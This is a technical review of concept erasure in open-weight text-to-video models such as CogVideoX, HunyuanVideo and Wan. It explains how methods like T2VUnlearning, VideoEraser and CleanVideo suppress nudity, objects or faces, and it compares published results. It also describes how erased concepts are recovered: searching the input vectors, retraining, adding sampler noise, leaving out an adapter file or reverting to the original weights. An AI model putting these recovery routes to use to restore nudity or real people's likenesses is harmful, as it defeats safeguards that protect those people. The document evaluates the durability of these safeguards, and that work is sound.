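# Does Concept Erasure in Video Generation Models Survive Attempts to Undo It?

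## How open video models are built, and what erasing a concept means

A text-to-video model is a neural network that turns a written description into a short clip. Developers often train these models on huge collections of unfiltered footage, from which the models learn unwanted concepts such as nudity, copyrighted characters and the faces of real people. Concept erasure is any change to a generative model, or to how someone runs it, that stops the model from producing a chosen concept. Much of the literature calls it unlearning. Filtering the footage and retraining from scratch would be cleaner, but Ye, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *T2VUnlearning*, dismiss that approach as too expensive to be feasible.

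Whether an erasure lasts matters mainly for open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the weights) anyone can download, run and alter. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can check users' prompts and the clips the model generates. Once someone downloads the weights, the only protection left is whatever is built into them, and that person can change them.

### From a sentence to a clip

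Generation begins with a text encoder, a language network that converts the prompt into a list of vectors, roughly one for each word or word fragment. Wan 2.2, a video model from Alibaba, uses an encoder called T5, according to the community article *Wan 3.0 Ecosystem Signals* (2026). The rest of the system receives only these vectors. There are far more possible vectors than possible sentences, so a model may never show an erased concept for any sentence a person would type, yet still generate it from a vector that no sentence produces.

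Video has too many pixels to generate directly. *FADE* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) ran its erasure experiments on 81-frame clips at 832 by 480 pixels, each containing about 32 million pixels. A second network, the video autoencoder (VAE in the papers), compresses clips into a much smaller array of numbers, called the latent, and expands latents back into clips. In the Wan2.1 model that *FADE* edited, 81 frames become 21 latent frames. Alibaba Cloud reports that one Wan2.2 model compresses clips by a factor of four in time and sixteen along each side of the image. Because the model generates video in the latent, an erasure method described as working frame by frame actually works on groups of about four frames.

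The main network learns to clean up noise. In training, a program takes the latent $x_0$ of a real clip and mixes in random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = \alpha_t x_0 + \sigma_t \epsilon$$

Here $t$ measures how far the corruption has progressed, and the coefficients $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$ set the proportions of clip and noise. The network takes the noisy latent, the prompt $c$ and $t$ as input, and in the simplest design it predicts the noise. Training minimizes the squared difference between the predicted noise and the noise added.

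Generating a new clip reverses this process. The network starts from pure noise, estimates the noise to remove, removes a little of it and repeats. Li and colleagues used 50 steps. Pika H3 Flex, a newer open model, needs six steps, according to gen-ai.news' *Pika-Labs releases Pika-H3-Flex open weights on Hugging Face* (2026). Early steps settle the structure of the scene and late ones refine the texture. Some Wan 2.2 models use separate sub-networks for the noisier and cleaner stages, as *Mixture of Video Experts* describes, and editing one leaves the other unchanged.

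Current video models mostly predict a velocity instead of the noise. In CogVideoX, an open model that appears in many erasure papers, the velocity is a weighted mix of the noise and the clean latent. The noisy latent is another mix of the same two ingredients, so the clean latent follows from the pair by simple algebra. HunyuanVideo, from the Chinese company Tencent, and Wan use a variant called flow matching. Picture a straight line from a sample of noise to a clip,

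$$x_s = (1-s)\,\epsilon + s\,x_0,$$

with $s$ running from 0 to 1. The velocity along that line is $x_0 - \epsilon$ at every point, and the network learns to estimate it from the noisy latent and the prompt. Generation then means following the estimated velocity from noise to clip in small steps. For erasure the choice between the two designs hardly matters. Ye and colleagues write one training loss for both and use the same symbol, $v$, for either kind of velocity.

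One more formula recurs in the erasure literature. A model that simply follows its prompt-conditioned prediction tends to follow the prompt weakly, and classifier-free guidance is the standard remedy. At each step the network makes two predictions, one with the prompt and one without, and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

$$v_{\text{guided}} = v_\theta(x_t, t) + w\,\big[v_\theta(x_t, c, t) - v_\theta(x_t, t)\big]$$

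The subscript $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. The term in brackets is the direction in which the prompt pulls the clip, and $w$ sets the strength of that pull. At $w = 1$ the formula gives the ordinary prediction with the prompt. Li and colleagues generated their clips at $w = 5$. Putting a minus sign in front of $w$ moves the clip away from whatever $c$ describes. T2VUnlearning trains that reversed pull into the model.

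### Where text meets picture

The denoising network in these models is a diffusion transformer. It cuts the latent into small patches, or visual tokens, and passes them through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention updates each token using information from the others. The network computes three vectors from every token, called a query, a key and a value. It compares one token's query with the other tokens' keys and mixes their values, weighted by how closely each key matches the query. A patch of road in frame 40 can therefore be updated with information from a wheel in frame 12 and from the word "truck" in the prompt.

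Open video models differ in how they take in text. CogVideoX joins text and visual tokens into a single sequence and applies attention across all of them, covering space, time and text together. HunyuanVideo first processes the two kinds of token in separate streams and later joins them. In an older design, text information reaches the visual tokens through a separate cross-attention step. Wan2.1 still uses this design, so Ye and colleagues are too sweeping when they state that recent video models have dropped cross-attention and conclude that fast weight edits designed for it in image models cannot work on them. Li and colleagues edit the key and value computations in Wan2.1's cross-attention as the first stage of their method. They also report that the advantage of the full method carries over to CogVideoX-2B and HunyuanVideo-1.5.

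Temporal attention creates a problem for concept erasure in video that still images don't have. Xie, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *PROBE*, a diagnostic study of erased video models, argue that traces of a concept can survive erasure in one part of a clip and spread to later frames through this attention. Li and colleagues describe a related failure, frame reactivation, in which the erased concept returns for a few frames even though the clip's average score is low.

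### Adapters

Few erasers retrain a whole video model. They usually add an adapter, a small trained module, and leave the rest frozen. The common low-rank kind, LoRA, works on one layer at a time. If the layer multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix $W$, the adapted layer computes

$$Wx + B D x,$$

where $D$ squeezes the input down to a handful of numbers and $B$ expands it again. A layer with a thousand inputs and a thousand outputs has a million weights. An adapter that squeezes to eight numbers has 16,000.

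The product $BD$ has the same shape as $W$, so a developer can add the two and publish the sum as an ordinary weight matrix. This doesn't work for an adapter whose strength varies with the prompt and the frame, such as the one in FADE. If a developer ships the adapter as a separate file, anyone can recover the unerased model by leaving that file out. How the developer packages the erasure can therefore matter as much as how well the training went. Hobbyists can also use the same kind of adapter to teach a model a new face, or to restore an erased one, with little compute.

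### The models under test and the models in use

Research on video erasure relies on three families of open models: CogVideoX, HunyuanVideo and Wan. Ye and colleagues used HunyuanVideo and the 2-billion and 5-billion-parameter versions of CogVideoX. Xie and colleagues used the same two CogVideoX models and the 5-billion-parameter Wan2.2. Li and colleagues worked mostly with the smallest Wan2.1, which has 1.3 billion parameters, and ran further checks on the 14-billion-parameter version, CogVideoX-2B and HunyuanVideo-1.5. Tencent released HunyuanVideo-1.5 in November 2025, according to the European Open Source AI Index's *HunyuanVideo* entry.

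None of these leads the field in late 2026. *AA-Video-T2V v2.1 (Open Weights)*, Artificial Analysis' ranking of open models that generate video with sound from text, puts MiniMax H3 first. The Chinese company MiniMax released it in July 2026. Pika H3 Flex is next, followed by LTX-2.5 and LTX-2.3 from Lightricks. The older families may be missing partly because the ranking covers video with sound, which Wan 2.2 doesn't produce. The gap between open and closed models has narrowed a good deal. Sutter (2026), in *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026*, found an open-weight model among the top three of all video models on Artificial Analysis' preference votes in mid-November. More open models may come, as Sand.ai launched MAGI-2 on 25 November and says it plans to release the weights, according to 爱范儿's *Seedance 2.5 级别，价格只要 1/10，我们实测了计划开源的 MAGI-2* (2026).

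Alibaba, by contrast, seems to be moving away from releasing weights. Punto Informatico's *Alibaba, il nuovo generatore video Wan3.0 è più potente di Veo?* says the company offers Wan3.0 through its own cloud services. Pinggy's *AI video generation*, a vendor's blog, says Alibaba stopped releasing Wan weights after version 2.2. That cannot be strictly right, because in July 2026 Alibaba published the weights of a specialised dance model built on Wan. For general-purpose models, though, the claim is consistent with the ranking site Arena, which lists Alibaba's leading entries as proprietary.

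People still use older weights, though. The 5-billion-parameter Wan2.2 had 166,000 downloads in thirty days when *Wan 3.0 Ecosystem Signals* appeared in July 2026, and Alibaba Cloud says the model can make a five-second clip in several minutes on a single consumer graphics card. Erasure results on Wan therefore apply to software that many people run. It is less clear how far they apply to H3. That model has 33 billion parameters, according to The Decoder's *China's MiniMax H3 is the first open model to top an AI*, about 25 times as many as the main model in FADE. Its basic parts are familiar, and vLLM's *MiniMax H3* lists them as a text encoder, a video autoencoder and diffusion transformers. But H3 has two of those transformers, one for text prompts and one for prompts that include reference images, clips or sounds. Erasing a concept from the first would leave the second unchanged, and a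 user who can supply a photograph has less need to name its subject in the prompt.

### Suppression and removal

Li and colleagues erased everyday objects, including garbage trucks, from Wan2.1 and used an image classifier to judge the frames it produced. The classifier recognised a garbage truck at an average rate of 78.2 per cent before the erasure and 4.1 per cent afterwards. The erasure suppressed the concept well, since ordinary prompts now rarely produce it. Removal would mean that the model had lost the ability to produce the concept and would have to be taught it again. The drop in recognition is compatible with either suppression or removal. The network might no longer encode what a garbage truck looks like, or it might encode it as well as before and have lost only the link between the words and that encoding.

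The same experiment suggests what true removal would look like. The benchmark has ten object classes, but Li and colleagues left out the tench, a freshwater fish, because Wan2.1 could not generate it even before any erasure. As far as prompting can show, the model never learned to draw a tench, so anyone who wants tench videos must supply the knowledge from outside. After a true removal, anyone who wanted garbage truck videos would have to do the same.

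Nudity is harder to specify than a truck because it has no single name, and a prompt can call for it through a painting style or a situation without using any obvious word. It also involves skin, anatomy and body movement, which the model needs for other purposes. An erasure method can break the link between explicit words and explicit pictures fairly easily. Removing the model's ability to generate nudity while leaving it able to show a swimmer requires a much more precise change, and it is not obvious that such a change is possible.

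Erasing a named politician poses a different difficulty. The concept is narrow, a single face, and the name identifies it easily. Suppression may mean only that prompting with the name now produces a stranger. But the model must still draw faces in general, and the politician's face is one arrangement of features among the many it can draw. If it can build any face from a good enough description or a few photographs, removing one person's likeness from the weights may do little to keep that person out of its videos. H3 and its rivals also generate sound, so a likeness may include a voice, but the evaluations in the video erasure papers cover only frames.

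Most erasure methods aim to suppress a concept, even when their developers speak of forgetting. Ye and colleagues, for example, aim to lower the probability that the model generates videos matching the concept. A model can fully meet that goal while its weights still hold everything needed to generate the concept. Even suppression is hard to achieve. Ye and colleagues report that when they adapted an image-style method to video, a model trained to forget "beagle dog" still generated one when the prompt mentioned a grassy lawn.

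Telling the two outcomes apart requires trying to bring the concept back. Xie and colleagues do this by frozen-weight probing, a search for an input that restores the concept while the model's weights stay fixed. They reason that if the weights never change, whatever returns must have been in them all along. They conclude that every erasure they tested on video models left some recoverable capacity. They acknowledge that a failed search shows resistance to that kind of search but does not prove removal.

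The other route is relearning, which means training the weights further. Recovering a concept this way is even weaker evidence that the model still had it, because a capable model can learn almost anything, such as what a tench looks like, from enough footage. The amount of training matters more. If the model can generate garbage trucks again after a small fraction of the training that a new object would need, it already had most of the concept. Durability, the central property in this report, is how far an erasure holds against a given kind and amount of effort to undo it, so a claim of durability is meaningless unless it specifies that effort.

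### What the adversary holds

What someone can do to recover an erased concept depends on their access to the model. Customers of a hosted service have the least access because they can only enter text prompts. They can rephrase, misspell or hint at the concept, but the provider sees each request and can block it, filter the video, or quickly replace the model. Suppression that survives clever wording may be enough for a hosted service.

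MiniMax explained the difference between hosted models and open weights while defending its licence for H3. The licence for the weights excludes users in the United States, the European Union, Britain and South Korea unless they apply for permission, while the hosted version is available worldwide. In *Any License Question Ask here!*, a question-and-answer page beside the weights, the company says that on its own servers it can enforce safeguards against copyright infringement and misuse involving minors. It says the same level of compliance is much harder to ensure with open weights, because users can deploy, modify and redistribute the model on their own. One user, who introduced himself as the creator of an "uncensored" version of LTX-2.3, asked on that page whether he might do the same to H3.

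That user has the second level of access, known as white-box access, and can inspect and change the model's weights and code. Such a person can give the model inputs that no prompt box would accept, train it further, or switch off a safeguard that sits in a separate module. MiniMax gave easier customisation as one of its reasons for releasing H3, and open video models are attractive in large part because people can fine-tune them on their own characters and footage. An erasure therefore has to survive routine retraining by users, many of whom have no interest in the erased concept.

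At the third level, the adversary has both the original and the erased weights. This is the normal case in research on video, though it would be an extreme assumption for a model that its developer erased before anyone outside had a copy. Ye and colleagues started from public CogVideoX and HunyuanVideo weights and then published their erased versions, so anyone can download both. The European Open Source AI Index's *Wan* entry lists Wan2.2 under Apache 2.0, a permissive licence that lets anyone pass copies on. By mid-2025, people had downloaded Alibaba's earlier open Wan models more than 5.4 million times, by Alibaba Cloud's count. A developer who erases a concept after such a release can publish a new file but cannot recall the old ones, so a person who wants the missing concept can use the original weights instead of trying to recover it from the erased ones.

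The third level is also relevant to the measurements. Xie and colleagues probe only the erased model, but to keep the comparison clean, they use the unerased one to make the reference clips that guide their search. Their recoveries therefore come from a tester with both models, and the numbers may differ for someone with only the erased one.

For an erasure to last, the concept would have to stay out of every frame under any wording, even when someone searches directly among the vectors that represent words. Teaching it back would have to take about as much training as teaching it to a model that never had it. The model would have to remain good at everything else, or users would have no reason to prefer it to an unerased one. If the model is already in circulation, the original weights would also have to be out of reach, which no change to the network can achieve.

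## Training a video model to avoid a concept

The earliest attempt to erase concepts from a text-to-video model, *Unlearning Concepts from Text-to-Video Diffusion Models* (Liu and Tan, 2024), changed the model's text encoder but not its video network. The video model, LaVie, shared its text encoder with an image model, Stable Diffusion 1.5. Liu and Tan trained the encoder inside the image model, which takes less compute, and then put it into LaVie. Training made the image model worse at denoising pictures of the concept when the prompt contained its name. It required only four generated pictures and took about 100 seconds on a gaming graphics card.

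Liu and Tan show example clips but give no success rates. The original LaVie drew Snoopy walking in a park, while the altered version drew the shadow of a wolf. Erasing the Eiffel Tower also turned the Tokyo Tower into an ordinary building. The method could separate two senses of a word, since a model trained on pictures of saxophones and musicians still produced a dancer when prompted about dancing jazz. But the method removed only the link from the word to the concept and left the network that draws the clips unchanged, so that network could still draw everything it could before.

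T2VUnlearning, by Ye and colleagues, trains the video network itself. The figures below come from the second version of their paper, posted on 30 May 2025. The abstract of the 29 September revision describes the same components but gives no numbers.

### The recipe

T2VUnlearning trains an adapter on a single V100, a data-centre chip from 2017. Erasing one concept takes about two hours for HunyuanVideo or the smaller CogVideoX model, and about four hours for the larger CogVideoX model.

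The developer prompts the original model for the concept and trains on the clips it generates, so nobody has to collect footage of nudity. But the training covers only the versions of the concept that those prompts produce.

The wording of the training prompts matters a lot. CogVideoX and HunyuanVideo work best with long descriptions, so their developers use language models to expand users' short requests. A network that has learned to avoid the single word "nudity" may still produce it when given a paragraph about lighting, furniture and an unclothed figure. Ye and colleagues therefore trained on long, varied prompts for the concept written by a language model, a method they call prompt augmentation.

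The training target starts from a statement about probabilities. The erased model should generate a clip $x$ less often the more strongly the original model associates that clip with the concept $c$:

$$P_{\text{new}}(x) \propto \frac{P(x)}{P(c \mid x)^{\eta}}$$

The exponent $\eta$ sets the strength of the erasure. Suppose the original model is equally likely to generate two clips, and $c$ describes the first with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.1. The second clip becomes 9 times as likely as the first with $\eta = 1$, and 729 times as likely with $\eta = 3$.

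Nobody can compute these probabilities for a whole video, but a diffusion model only needs to know in which direction they rise. Bayes' theorem replaces $P(c \mid x)$ with the ratio of $P(x \mid c)$ to $P(x)$, times a constant. Taking logarithms and then gradients removes the constant and turns the ratio into a difference between two predictions the network already makes, one with the prompt and one without. The target is

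$$v_{\text{neg}} = v_\theta(x_t, t) - \eta\,\big[v_\theta(x_t, c, t) - v_\theta(x_t, t)\big],$$

where both predictions on the right come from the original model. Training minimizes the squared difference between $v_{\text{neg}}$ and what the adapted network predicts when it receives $c$.

A prediction contains one number for every entry in the latent. If the original model predicts 1.0 for an entry without the prompt and 1.4 with it, the concept raises that entry by 0.4. With $\eta = 3$ the target is $1.0 - 3 \times 0.4 = -0.2$, so the adapted network learns to lower the entry by three times as much as the concept would have raised it. With $\eta = 0$ the target would be 1.0, and the prompt would have no effect. With $\eta = 7$ the target would be −1.8.

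Classifier-free guidance then multiplies the effect. If the adapter matches its target and leaves the prediction without a prompt unchanged, a sampler with guidance strength $w$ pushes away from the concept with a force of $w\eta$. At $w = 5$ and $\eta = 3$, the guided value for the example entry falls from 3.0 in the original model to −5.0 in the erased one. This large correction pushes the sample away from the concept but not toward any replacement. *Set You Straight* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) argues from work on image models that erasure without a replacement concept can disrupt sampling and leave visual artifacts.

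Two further terms in the training loss limit the damage:

$$L = L_{\text{unlearn}} + \alpha L_{\text{loc}} + \beta L_{\text{pre}}$$

The localization term, $L_{\text{loc}}$, uses the network's attention, which shows how strongly each patch of the clip responds to the word for the concept. Patches with a strong response form a mask, and the loss penalizes the adapter for changing anything outside it. In a clip of a nude figure in a bedroom, the bedroom should stay as it was. The preservation term, $L_{\text{pre}}$, keeps the network's predictions for a related concept close to what they were before training. For nudity, Ye and colleagues chose "person" as the related concept.

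They used both terms only on HunyuanVideo. In all the CogVideoX experiments they set $\beta$ to zero, which switches preservation off.

### How much it suppresses, and at what cost

The usual measure for nudity is the nudity rate, the share of generated frames that a detector labels as containing nudity. Ye and colleagues tested each model on prompts written by a language model, 100 for CogVideoX and 50 for HunyuanVideo. The rate fell from 57.10 to 19.73 per cent on CogVideoX-2B, from 61.80 to 16.47 per cent on CogVideoX-5B and from 78.08 to 12.73 per cent on HunyuanVideo. These reductions are large, but even in the best case about one frame in eight still contained nudity, on prompts that made no attempt to get around the erasure. Both CogVideoX models ended with higher rates than HunyuanVideo despite a stronger setting ($\eta = 7$, compared with 3 for HunyuanVideo), so how well a value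 of $\eta$ works on one model does not reliably predict how well it will work on another.

Ye and colleagues then varied the method on HunyuanVideo. The object score in the table measures how reliably the model generates ordinary objects named in the prompt.

| HunyuanVideo | Nudity rate (%) | Object score |
|---|---|---|
| Full method, η = 3 | 12.73 | 87.00 |
| η = 1 | 37.92 | not given |
| η = 7 | 1.22 | 73.52 |
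| No prompt augmentation | 50.69 | 86.23 |
| No localization term | 0.45 | 81.84 |
| No preservation term | 8.37 | 68.37 |

Prompt augmentation accounts for most of the reduction in nudity. Without it the nudity rate rises to 50.69 per cent, so the reversed target alone achieved only about two-fifths of the full reduction. Augmentation also seems to have no drawback, as the object score hardly changes. However, the comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of augmentation, because the test prompts came from the same kind of language-model rewriting as the training prompts. In a separate test on HunyuanVideo with SafeSora, a collection of human-written prompts, the erasure eliminated more than 80 per cent of the detections of genitals, buttocks and female breasts.

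Raising the strength setting $\eta$ from 3 to 7 cuts the nudity rate to 1.22 per cent but also lowers the object score from 87.00 to 73.52. A developer could therefore make almost any result look good by raising $\eta$ and reporting only the nudity rate.

Oddly, the run without the localization term has less nudity than the $\eta = 7$ run and a better object score. On these two measures, a developer who wanted strong suppression would do better to drop the term than to increase $\eta$. But the measures may miss some of the damage. The object score covers things such as bicycles and boats, while poorly confined nudity erasure is most likely to affect clothed people. Ye and colleagues say that dropping the term degrades other content.

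They also erased objects, and the damage to neighbouring concepts is easier to see in those tests. They erased ten classes from CogVideoX-2B one at a time, made 20 clips of each class and ran an image classifier on every frame. Before erasure, the classifier's first guess was right in 78.4 per cent of frames on average. Afterwards, it named the erased class in 7.6 per cent of frames, and its accuracy on the nine classes the model was supposed to keep fell to 54.0 per cent.

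Erasing garbage trucks had the most extreme effect. "Garbage truck" was never among the classifier's five best guesses for any frame, but recognition of the other classes dropped to 42.0 per cent. Churches were erased less completely. "Church" was the classifier's first guess in only 18 per cent of frames but among its five best guesses in 60 per cent, so the model was apparently still drawing something close to one. The success rate of 97.65 per cent for cassette players means little, because the original model produced a recognisable one in only about a fifth of frames.

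It is uncertain how much of the collateral damage comes from the method itself. The object runs used the strongest setting and no preservation term, and on HunyuanVideo dropping that term lowered the object score by more than 18 points. But part of the difficulty may come from the network. *Where Concept Erasure Should Occur*, a 2026 paper on video transformers, reports that a concept's signal is easy to separate from others only at certain depths of the network.

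Ye and colleagues also applied T2VUnlearning to the faces of five politicians and heads of state, which are much more alike than objects such as trucks and churches.

### What the training changes

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani et al., 2025) describes two ways in which erasure might work inside an image model. In the first, erasure interferes with guidance, the process by which a prompt steers generation. If the erased concept is "church", the model can still generate a church, but the word "church" no longer makes it do so. In the second, erasure makes the model less likely to generate a church at all, with or without a prompt. Guidance still steers the model towards churches, but because they are now improbable outputs, the model generates something similar instead.

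In the guidance formula, interference changes the bracketed term, which is the gap between the predictions with and without the prompt. This is suppression by definition. Lowering the concept's likelihood changes the prediction without the prompt, which can remove the concept if the change goes far enough.

The probability formula in T2VUnlearning's derivation fits the second account, because it covers every clip the model might generate, whatever the prompt. But the training loss fits the first, since it corrects only the prediction that the network makes when it receives $c$. The adapter may also make nude clips less likely under unrelated prompts, but no term in the loss requires this. A network that matched the target exactly would still hold a detailed estimate of the concept, because it needs the direction towards nudity to point the other way.

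Lu and colleagues looked for signs of each account in Stable Diffusion 1.4, an image model, after erasing ten kinds of object and three painters' styles from it. They compared seven erasure methods. UCE and RECE use a direct formula to rewrite the layers that connect text to image. ESD fine-tunes the network towards a reversed target of the same form as T2VUnlearning's. One version, ESD-x, changes only those connecting layers, while another, ESD-u, changes the network more widely. Gradient ascent trains the model to get worse at the concept. The task-vector method trains it to get better at the concept, then subtracts that change from the weights. STEREO searches for prompts that bring the concept back and trains against them.

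If an erasure only interferes with guidance, the concept should return when something other than the ordinary prompt steers generation. One test was frozen-weight probing, which the table lists as input search. In another, the original model began an image and the erased model finished it. A third kept the ordinary prompt but added extra random noise during generation, so that the image could depart from its usual path. The table uses figures from the May 2025 preprint and shows the percentage of images in which a classifier recognised the erased concept. The last column gives the classifier's accuracy on concepts that had not been erased.

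| Method (image model) | Ordinary prompt | Input search | Finishing a started image | Added noise | Other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 62.1 | 21.9 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 54.8 | 30.7 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 45.4 | 13.0 | 71.7 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 36.9 | 27.7 | 70.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 21.2 | 1.1 | 52.8 |
| Task vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 6.1 | 11.0 | 60.4 |
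| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 52.2 |

On ordinary prompts, the seven methods look similar, and ESD-u, with a recognition rate of 1.0 per cent, looks better than the task-vector method, at 2.2. They differ widely when tested by searching for an input that brings the concept back, with recognition at 71.2 per cent for UCE and 0.6 for gradient ascent. The results also depend on the search technique. A second technique brought the concept back in only 7.2 per cent of RECE's images, compared with 58.2 for the first, so RECE would have seemed fairly durable if tested only with the second.

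The test with started images needs careful interpretation because the original model contributes part of the result. In the version shown here, the original model completed the first fifth of the steps, when the layout of a picture takes shape. All seven erased models got the same kind of head start, but the one erased with gradient ascent turned it into a recognisable concept only 3.2 per cent of the time. The head start alone therefore does not explain UCE's 62.1 per cent. However, gradient ascent had also badly damaged the model's other concepts, so some of its failures may come from a general loss of ability to generate images.

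Added noise recovers less, but it is in some ways more troubling because it requires no search. Lu and colleagues generated several images and kept the one closest to the concept, which raises the numbers. With a standard sampler that adds ordinary amounts of noise, UCE's figure was already 16.9 per cent, compared with 21.9 per cent with the extra noise. Much of that erasure's apparent success therefore depended on testing it with a sampler that adds no noise, and users choose their own samplers.

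Another test gave the erased model a picture of the concept with its middle blanked out and had it fill the gap. The classifier's scores are not very informative here, because it saw the whole picture, including the part the model had not drawn. A separate measure of the filled region alone is more informative. By that measure, the model erased with the task-vector method, which had resisted the input search, restored the concept about as well as models erased with methods that had failed that search. It also filled in recognisable pieces of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*. Models erased with STEREO or gradient ascent produced little that made sense.

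In the NeurIPS version of their paper, Lu and colleagues added a test in which a small classifier, trained to recognise the concept in half-finished images, steers each step of generation. Traces of the concept appeared even in models that had resisted the other tests. This is weaker evidence that the erased model kept the concept, because the classifier supplies some of the information about what the concept looks like.

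Lu and colleagues also examined what the models generated in place of the erased concept. If a method removes the concept but leaves guidance working, the model should keep generating the same related concept, whereas the substitutes should vary if the method breaks guidance. Gradient ascent and the task-vector method tended to produce one consistent substitute, while both versions of ESD produced a wide mix. The researchers acknowledge that a method that only breaks guidance can sometimes produce consistent substitutes too.

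They conclude that most existing methods steer a model away from a concept but leave the underlying representation in place. The evidence for this is good for UCE and ESD, which failed several unrelated tests. The evidence that any method removed a concept is weaker. STEREO held up against the input search but then reproduced the concept in 21.2 per cent of started images. Gradient ascent passed nearly every test, but recognition of other concepts was only 52.2 per cent, and a model that has become worse at drawing in general will also pass a test that checks whether it can no longer draw a church.

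The method in the table most similar to T2VUnlearning is ESD-u, which has the same training target and also trains well beyond the connecting layers. This similarity suggests that a video model trained with T2VUnlearning should rarely show the concept under ordinary prompts, but that much of the concept should be recoverable with other kinds of steering. Prompt augmentation should help against unusual wording, which ESD has no defence against. The localization and preservation terms probably make the concept easier to recover, since they keep the rest of the network close to its original state. These predictions are inferred from an older image model with a different architecture, but they fit what Xie and colleagues found when they probed erased video models.

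The damage that T2VUnlearning did to other objects does not show that it removed the target concept, even though the methods that resisted recovery best in the image experiments also hurt other concepts most. SAFREE manipulates the prompt without changing any weights, so it removes nothing from the model. Yet in Ye and colleagues' comparison on CogVideoX-2B, it reduced recognition of the other nine classes to 53.5 per cent, slightly below T2VUnlearning's 54.0.

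## Safeguards attached to a model or edited into a few layers

T2VUnlearning needs hours of training for each concept and stores the result in adapters inside the video network. Other methods change only the prompt's vectors or the sampling steps, add a small module without changing the network's weights, or rewrite a few weight matrices by formula. A safeguard's location determines how easily someone with the weights can leave it out.

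### Changing the prompt or the sampling

The simplest method is the negative prompt, a second prompt $e$ that names the unwanted concept. Ordinary guidance starts from the network's prediction without a prompt and pushes towards its prediction with one. A negative prompt changes the starting point:

$$v_{\text{guided}} = v_\theta(x_t, e, t) + w\,\big[v_\theta(x_t, c, t) - v_\theta(x_t, e, t)\big]$$

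The sampler now moves away from the prediction for the concept and towards the prediction for the user's prompt $c$. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *VideoEraser* that if a carefully worded prompt makes the two predictions coincide, the bracketed difference is zero and the sampler follows the prediction for the concept itself.

Negative prompts work much better on some models than on others. Xu and colleagues found that negative prompts cut the average recognition of ten object classes from 77.4 to 10.9 per cent on AnimateDiff, an older video model built around an image model. *Where Concept Erasure Should Occur* reports a smaller drop, from 61.8 to 54.3 per cent, on the newer Wan2.2-5B.

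SAFREE, by Jaehong Yoon and colleagues, also changes the prompt's vectors. According to Li and colleagues, it projects the vectors of risky words away from a subspace that represents the concept, then filters the denoising process.

VideoEraser also has two stages. The first looks for the words responsible for the concept. It masks the prompt's tokens one at a time and recomputes the average of the prompt's vectors. If masking a token moves that average away from the concept by more than a set margin, VideoEraser treats the token as a trigger. From the trigger's vector $x$ it subtracts the part that lies along the concept's direction $u$, a vector of length one:

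$$x_\perp = x - (u \cdot x)\,u$$

It then projects the result onto the direction of the prompt's average vector, so the replacement fits the rest of the sentence. All other tokens keep their vectors, which should protect the rest of the scene.

The average still includes the trigger word, so this last projection can bring back some of the concept. That may be one reason the first stage is weak when used alone. In a test of the separate parts, it lowered recognition of the erased concept only from 73.9 to 48.4 per cent.

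The second stage, which acts on the sampling, does most of the work. It keeps ordinary guidance towards the edited prompt $c'$ and subtracts a pull towards the concept:

$$v_{\text{guided}} = v_\theta(x_t, t) + w\,\Big\{\big[v_\theta(x_t, c', t) - v_\theta(x_t, t)\big] - \mu\,\big[v_\theta(x_t, e, t) - v_\theta(x_t, t)\big]\Big\}$$

Suppose that for one entry in the latent the network predicts 1.0 without a prompt, 1.3 with the edited prompt and 1.4 for the concept. With $w = 5$ and $\mu = 0.5$, the guided value is $1.0 + 5 \times (0.3 - 0.2) = 1.5$, compared with 2.5 under ordinary guidance. Xu and colleagues increase $\mu$ as denoising proceeds, because a large value in the early steps would disturb the layout of the scene. They also average it over all the frames to avoid flicker. This stage alone reduced recognition to 11.9 per cent, and both stages together reduced it to 3.9 per cent.

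Xu and colleagues designed the second stage partly to fix the weakness of negative prompts, but their formula doesn't obviously do so. The formula makes $\mu$ proportional to the gap between the predictions for the edited prompt and for the concept. When the two predictions coincide, $\mu$ is zero and only ordinary guidance remains, which pulls towards the concept at full strength. VideoEraser still held up better than negative prompts against adversarial wording in their tests, perhaps because the first stage changes the prompt enough that the two predictions are seldom so close.

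Negative prompts and VideoEraser both compute the network's prediction for the concept at every denoising step. They work only because the network can still depict the concept, so neither removes it from the network.

### Adding a module to unchanged weights

A module inside the network can respond to the clip as it forms, which an edit to the prompt cannot do. Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CleanVideo*, insert modules that change each visual token along a few directions and leave the rest of it alone. Let $h$ be the vector that a layer holds for one token. A matrix $R$ reads off its coordinates along those directions, of which there are four in CogVideoX-2B. A second, trained calculation, $Ah + b$, supplies replacement coordinates. The module outputs

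$$h' = h + R^{\top}\big[g \odot (Ah + b - Rh)\big],$$

where $g$ is a set of gates between 0 and 1, one for each direction, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. If a coordinate is 2.0, its replacement is 0.5 and the gate is 0.6, the new coordinate is $2.0 + 0.6 \times (0.5 - 2.0) = 1.1$. With the gate at zero, the token passes through unchanged.

Each gate is the product of three numbers. One depends on the visual token and the prompt, one on the denoising step, and one on the prompt alone. If all three are 0.9, the gate is about 0.73. If one drops to 0.1, the gate is about 0.08 and the module does very little. This is meant to protect harmless clips, such as a clothed woman on a beach, where the prompt might suggest nudity but the picture doesn't contain any. In a check on harmless prompts, the average gate stayed below 0.035. However, any input that keeps one of the three numbers low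 will also mostly switch off the erasure.

To train the module, Liao and colleagues used a language model to write pairs of prompts, for example one describing a naked swimmer and one the same swimmer in a swimsuit. The module learns to make the network respond to the first prompt as the original network responds to the second. Unlike T2VUnlearning, CleanVideo therefore always steers towards a replacement. A further loss keeps the gates near zero for prompts unrelated to the concept.

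Liao and colleagues count a clip as a failure if a detector flags even one frame, which is stricter than counting flagged frames. On the SafeSora prompts, CleanVideo cut the share of failed clips from 20.3 to 1.7 per cent on CogVideoX-2B and from 26.8 to 7.5 per cent on HunyuanVideo. With T2VUnlearning, the shares were 7.5 and 17.8 per cent respectively. On Ring-A-Bell, a set of prompts built to get around safeguards, CleanVideo cut HunyuanVideo's rate from 61.6 to 7.9 per cent. Most measures of video quality changed little, although the score for human actions on CogVideoX-2B fell from 0.94 to 0.90.

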